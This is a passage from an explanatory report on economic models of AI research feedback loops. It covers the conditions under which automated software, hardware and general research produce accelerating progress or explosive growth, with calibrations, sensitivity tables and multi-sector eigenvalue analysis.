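| GATE, 0.5 applied to dollars, spending proportional to S | λ_S = 0.5, φ_S = 0.4 | 0.93 | 90 |
| GATE, 0.5 applied to labour, spending proportional to S | λ_S = 0.175, φ_S = 0.4 | 1.17 | 267 |
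| GATE, constant spending | φ_S = 0.4 | 1.32 | 563 |

The models agree exactly when research input consists only of labour and grows in proportion to software. They differ in what the 0.5 applies to. If it is an exponent on labour and compute together, Davidson and Houlden's equal shares halve the effect of labour, and the feedback loop slows down. In GATE, converting labour to dollars does the same.

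The models' results differ more when software efficiency has a ceiling. Assume that the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting efficiency, research stays proportional to software, and every run starts at the same growth rate. Davidson and Houlden's rule (with α = 1) lowers r_cog at each doubling. Progress speeds up until the fourth doubling, which takes 10.5 months, and then slows. Ten doublings take 137 months in total.

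GATE's rule with 0.5 applied to dollars takes 154 months, and progress slows from the beginning. GATE's ceiling term reduces the growth rate as soon as software improves, so progress accelerates only if λ − β exceeds 1/ln(S_max/S). With λ − β = 0.1, the ceiling has to be more than 22,000 times the current level. At GATE's lower published ceiling of 10,000, software progress never accelerates, and at the higher one of 100,000, it accelerates for about two doublings.

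## Models that state the condition through elasticities

The takeoff models each assume a particular equation for research. Cunningham and colleagues need only elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. An analyst who can measure how strongly each step of the feedback loop responds to the step before doesn't need to know the form of the underlying equations.

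### Two routes from existing software to new software

Here "new software" means the annual increase in software efficiency (A). A 1 percent rise in A affects new software in two ways. First, existing discoveries directly help or hinder researchers, which under Jones's law changes new software by φ percent, where φ = 1 − β. Second, better software makes AI systems more capable, so they do more research.

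Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of A rises with A while human labour and training compute stay fixed. The growth rate is new software divided by A, so new software has to rise by more than 1 percent when A rises by 1 percent. The condition is therefore:

direct response + response through AI capability > 1

To measure the response through capability, they assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute combine into one quantity of research effort. They write R for it, and it corresponds to research input, I. The response is then a product of three elasticities:

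- λ, the response of new software to research input
- u, the response of research input to AI capability
- v, the response of AI capability to software efficiency

Substituting these into the condition and rearranging gives:

1 − β + λuv > 1

λuv > β

(λ/β) × u × v > 1

The ratio λ/β is r, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research. The product uv is the percentage by which research input rises when A rises by 1 percent, so it is the m in the earlier threshold r > 1/m. If uv = 1, the condition becomes r > 1. One way to get uv = 1 is to assume that AI systems do all the research and that research input is proportional to A.

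With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.25 and the direct response is 0.6. If uv is 1, the response through capability is 0.5, so the sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If uv is 0.5, the sum is 0.85 and progress slows.

The rearrangement assumes that β is positive.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research input. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two thirds each year, which means A triples. For research input, they use a threefold yearly rise in staff and a similar rise in chips. Both growth rates are then ln 3, so r is 1.

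They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so a one-point rise in the index raises the natural log of capability by one. Across AI models, the index rises about 6.5 points for each natural-log unit of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in training compute would, so v is also 6.5. This assumption may fail if gains depend on scale.

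The choice of scale for capability doesn't affect the result, because a scale that halved v would double u.

Nobody has measured u, so they solve for the value that would meet the condition:

1 × u × 6.5 > 1

u > 0.154

One extra index point therefore has to raise research input by about 15 percent (17 percent exactly, since 0.154 is a change in logs). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent.

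They then roughly estimate the actual value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies from that time had not established that AI made engineers more productive. In Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent per point.

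The three factors multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. On these figures, a doubling of software efficiency raises research input by 48 percent, and r would have to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate.

### How much the calibration could move

In a research note for METR, two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They are least certain about the link from capability to the pace of algorithmic progress. The table shows how the product changes when one input changes. The third column gives changes in logs.

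| Change to the calibration | r | Rise in research input per index point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Productivity gain of 2 times | 1 | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| Gain of 4 times for labour only, with a labour share of one third | 1 | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| Most of the gain came in the last 6 points | 1 | 16.3% | 1.06 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 8.7% | 1.18 |
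| The same, with AI help counted as research input | 1.0 | 8.7% | 0.57 |
| Coding agents take 5% of research spending | 0.73 | 8.7% | 0.41 |
| Software growth is speeding up 20% a year, with λ = 0.5 | 1.57 | 8.7% | 0.89 |

**Self-reported productivity.** Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4 percent per point. A gain in staff productivity also raises research input by a smaller factor, because research needs compute as well as labour. If labour's share is one third, making staff four times as productive raises research input by a factor of only 1.6.

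Correcting either problem moves the result further below the threshold. To reach 15 percent per point over 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

The engineers' fourfold report also describes Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from the index score for Claude Opus 4.8. This difference would reverse the conclusion only if the relevant gain in the index were 9 points or fewer.

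A more serious problem is that the average may hide a recent rise. Suppose AI made staff 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and four times as productive by the sixteenth. The gain per point would be 4 percent over the first ten and 16 percent over the last six, and the later rate is enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

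Other estimates of yearly growth in software (A) range from 1.5 times at small scale to ten times for the whole development process, including work after the main training run. Anson Ho's 2026 estimate of ten times would raise r to 2.1 and put the loop above the threshold.

But that calculation is inconsistent if the fast growth is recent. If AI help quadrupled research input over the 14 months between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Mythos Preview system card, then research input was growing nearly tenfold a year, and r falls back to about 1. An analyst who uses the productivity gain to calculate u should include the same gain in research input when calculating r.

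**Unknown spending shares.** The growth rate of research input is the average of each input's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. Staff and chips have grown at similar rates, so their shares hardly affect r. The compute that runs AI researchers has grown much faster, so its share affects r more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

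No company has published how much it spends on this compute, but even a small share of spending matters because the compute grows so quickly. If this compute averaged 5 percent of research spending during those six months, total research input would have grown at a rate of 1.5 a year in logs instead of 1.1. With software still tripling each year, r would be 0.73.

Cunningham and colleagues justify dividing growth rates by pointing to the smooth history of algorithmic progress, but they don't expect growth to stay balanced if AI feedback becomes strong. If the growth rate of A were rising by 20 percent a year, the correction for changing growth would raise r to 1.22 with λ at 1 and to 1.57 with λ at 0.5. The product would rise to 0.69 or 0.89, still below 1.

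### Estimating the response from a research budget

u can also be calculated from a company's budget, without surveys. Cunningham and colleagues write effective AI labour as the compute that runs AI researchers multiplied by capability to the power γ. γ measures how many extra copies of an AI researcher a gain in capability is worth. If the company spends its money as productively as possible, u equals γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

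Estimates from 2023 imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. Since the index rises 6.5 points per log unit of A, a 1 percent gain in A adds about 1 to 2 percent to effective AI labour. The top of this range matches Davidson and Houlden's estimate that a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about two doublings of the number of AI researchers.

With r = 1 and γ = 0.3, progress accelerates only if running AI researchers takes more than 51 percent of research spending. With γ = 0.15, even 100 percent would not quite be enough. If experiments take two thirds of the budget, AI researchers can take at most one third, and the product can't exceed 0.65 at r = 1 and γ = 0.3. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 1.5, even after AI had replaced all human researchers.

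This range for γ combines two older studies that used different tasks and different generations of AI models. It also doesn't account for how lower running costs increase the number of AI researchers.

### Growth spurts and narrow capabilities

AI systems may improve some parts of the software much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training requires two processes that each take half of the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, training needs 55% as much compute as before, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Further improvements to the same process can never raise the total gain above a factor of 2.

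At the start, a 1 percent improvement to that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. After the tenfold improvement, another 1 percent adds only 0.09 percent. The loop can therefore stay above the threshold for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster. Designing new architectures is harder to automate in this way because testing each design takes more resources.

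The loop also requires only the capabilities that help with AI research, so AI systems could get better at optimising algorithms at an accelerating rate while improving slowly at other work. For other capabilities to accelerate too, gains in A have to keep passing through to them, so the condition for this broader acceleration needs an extra term for any change in that pass-through.

Cunningham and colleagues put this term near zero for capability as the index measures it. The index has risen by a similar number of points for each doubling of training compute across many orders of magnitude. But that evidence comes from increases in compute, and improvements in algorithms might not follow the same pattern.

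### One research sector with partial automation

The calibration keeps the stock of chips fixed and treats software as the only technology that improves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. In its model, AI does part of the research in several sectors, progress in one sector helps research in the others, and the economy reinvests some of its output. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) gives the equations for an earlier version of the model.

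In their notation, φ stands for −β, so r is λ/(−φ), and the letter β stands for capital's share of output.

With one research sector, let f be the share of software research tasks that AI does. Research input is:

I = (human labour)^(1−f) × (AI labour)^f

If human labour is constant and AI labour is proportional to A, research input is proportional to A^f. Under Jones's law:

new software is proportional to A^(1−β+fλ)

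Progress accelerates if the exponent is above 1, which requires fλ > β, or:

f × r > 1

With r = 1.25, AI has to do more than 80 percent of the tasks, the same figure as in the earlier model where AI could replace people in any task. But f stays the same until developers automate another task, so better software alone can't get the loop past the threshold.

### Two sectors and the largest eigenvalue

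Now suppose AI also does research on computer hardware. Let H be the computing power of each chip, and hold the number of chips constant. AI labour is then proportional to A × H, because better chips also run more AI researchers, so better software speeds up hardware research and vice versa.

With subscripts S for software and H for hardware, the exponents form a two-by-two matrix. Each entry shows the percentage by which new technology rises after a 1 percent gain in one of the existing technologies:

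| | 1% more software efficiency (A) | 1% more computing per chip (H) |
|---|---|---|
| New software | 1 − β_S + f_S λ_S | f_S λ_S |
| New hardware | f_H λ_H | 1 − β_H + f_H λ_H |

With one sector, the matrix is a single number, and progress accelerates if that number is above 1. With two, the test uses the matrix's largest eigenvalue. For some combination of gains in A and H, new software and new hardware both rise by the same multiple of the original gains, and that multiple is the eigenvalue. If it is above 1, the growth rates of both technologies rise as the technologies improve.

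Suppose λ is 1 in both sectors. Software has β = 1.25, so its r is 0.8, and hardware has β = 0.2, so its r is 5, about the value for Moore's law. AI does all software research and 5 percent of hardware research. The matrix is:

| | A | H |
|---|---|---|
| New software | 0.75 | 1 |
| New hardware | 0.05 | 0.85 |

If A rises by 1 percent and H by 0.279 percent, new software rises by 0.75 + 0.279 = 1.029 percent. New hardware rises by 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.279 = 0.287 percent, which is 1.029 times 0.279. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 1.029, which is above 1, so progress accelerates.

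For this system there is a shortcut. The largest eigenvalue passes 1 when the two sectors' own shortfalls, multiplied together, are smaller than the product of the two cross-effects:

(β_S − f_S λ_S) × (β_H − f_H λ_H) < f_S λ_S × f_H λ_H

Multiplying out the left side, cancelling the common term and dividing by β_S β_H gives:

f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1

This form assumes that neither sector would accelerate alone. If one would, its own term exceeds 1 and the sum does too.

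In the example the sum is 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. Changing only the share of hardware research that AI does gives:

| Hardware research done by AI | f_S r_S + f_H r_H | Largest eigenvalue | Years until the equations reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | never |
| 4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | never |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.03 | 31 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 1.15 | 6 |

The last column assumes that software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, and that hardware begins in the proportion that the eigenvalue requires. In the 5 percent row, hardware initially improves about 36 percent a year, close to Moore's law. The time is 1/[(eigenvalue − 1) × growth rate of A], which is the earlier formula with the eigenvalue in place of 1 + λ − β.

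Crossing the threshold by a small margin therefore has little effect for decades. The example also ignores the years it takes for better chips to reach companies.

Forethought earlier gave the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 percent for improvements in chip technology and about 80 percent for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, but their order is consistent with the high r for transistor counts.

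#### Training and running as separate sectors

Cunningham and colleagues split software into two sectors, training efficiency and runtime efficiency. In their model, gains in either speed up research on both. As with software and hardware, the two sectors can accelerate together even if neither would alone.

Evidence from METR suggests that the runtime loop is currently weak. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. From interviews with the project's contributors, it estimated that each 1 percent speed-up cost about $2,500 of human labour. The agents found their first gains cheaply, but their progress had almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

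If other research tasks show the same pattern, running more copies of today's agents would add much less than the models assume. The agents' results come from one run on one task, so they are a reason to be cautious about high values of λ for AI labour, but they don't measure λ.

### Reinvesting output

AI can also speed up research by making the economy larger, because higher output pays for more chips. This changes the threshold. In a simple case with software and goods, suppose AI does a share f_Y of the work of producing goods and services, and companies spend a fixed share of output on machines and chips that wear out quickly. AI labour is then proportional to A × output.

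If labour's share of income is α and human labour is constant, output (Y) satisfies:

Y is proportional to (A × Y)^(α f_Y) × Y^(1−α)

Collecting the powers of Y on the left gives Y^(α(1−f_Y)), proportional to A^(α f_Y). Output is therefore proportional to A^(f_Y/(1−f_Y)), and AI labour, which is A × Y, is proportional to A^(1/(1−f_Y)). Reinvestment raises m from 1 to 1/(1 − f_Y), and the condition becomes:

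f_S r_S + f_Y > 1

If AI does all software research and 20 percent of the work of producing goods, r has to exceed 0.8 instead of 1.

Ordinary reinvestment without AI is far too weak to cause this. Davidson and colleagues represent today's economy with a β of 3.4 for general research and capital shares of 0.4 in production and 0.1 in research. These values give a largest eigenvalue of 0.44.

Adding hardware and general research gives the condition from their 2025 slides:

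f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_Y + f_T r_T/α > 1

Here f_T is the share of general research that AI does, and r_T is the return for the whole economy. They use r_T = 0.32 and α = 0.6, set r for hardware at 5 and round r for software to 1:

f_S + 5 f_H + f_Y + 0.5 f_T > 1

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, that share must exceed 1/7.5, or 13 percent. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report the same threshold for the 2026 paper in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They also find that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate. Below the threshold, the growth rate rises more steeply with automation as the sum approaches 1.

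Two thirds of the 13 percent result comes from hardware. The threshold would be 18 percent if r for hardware were 3, the value implied by the semiconductor industry's measured productivity, and about 28 percent if it were 1. The result therefore depends more on assumptions about the future of Moore's law than on assumptions about AI software.

Davidson and colleagues say that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in producing final goods. The 2025 coefficients give a factor of five for that comparison and a factor of ten when hardware research is compared with general research, so a reader reproducing the results should recompute the ratio.

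#### Reinvestment by one company

Cunningham and colleagues include reinvestment too, and their version can describe a single AI company whose budget grows as its AI improves. Let y be the percentage by which the budget rises with one extra index point. Their condition then adds three terms:

- the software loop, which is 0.56 in their calibration
- the effect of a larger budget on training compute, which is 6.5y if data is left out
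- the effect of a larger budget on research compute, which is r × 6.5y times compute's share of research spending

With r = 1 and a compute share of two thirds, the sum exceeds 1 when y is above about 0.04. If each index point increased the company's budget by more than 4 percent, and the company spent the extra money in proportion, the combined loops would accelerate even though the software loop alone would not.

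Cunningham and colleagues have no estimate of y. They report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors finance much of the spending, so revenue is a poor guide to how budgets respond to capability. They also expect economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop, because buying chips and earning revenue take time.

### The six-year simulation

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector.

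The 2025 coefficients show what this scenario requires. The 5 percent automation in the other sectors adds 0.05 × (5 + 1 + 0.5), or about 0.33, to the condition. Software therefore has to supply the remaining 0.67:

| Value used for software's r | Sum | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, other software in Erdil and colleagues | 1.63 | yes |
| 0.825, Stockfish | 1.15 | yes |
| 0.32, Ho and Whitfill's figure after correcting for compute | 0.65 | no |

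The last row is somewhat too pessimistic, because a growing economy would also buy more chips for experiments. But the model's software research uses only labour, so including experimental compute as a separate input could reverse the result, particularly if compute and labour are complements.

The simulation also assumes that tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, so output can grow without limit even if people still do 95 percent of the tasks in most sectors. Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year figure as a rough, illustrative calculation that leaves out bottlenecks, and say the 13 percent threshold relies on the same simplification.

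Davidson and colleagues, like Tadepalli, find that tasks still requiring people need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes them over quickly enough. Whether growth explodes then depends on the speed of automation as well as r, and estimates of r from past software progress contain no information about that speed.
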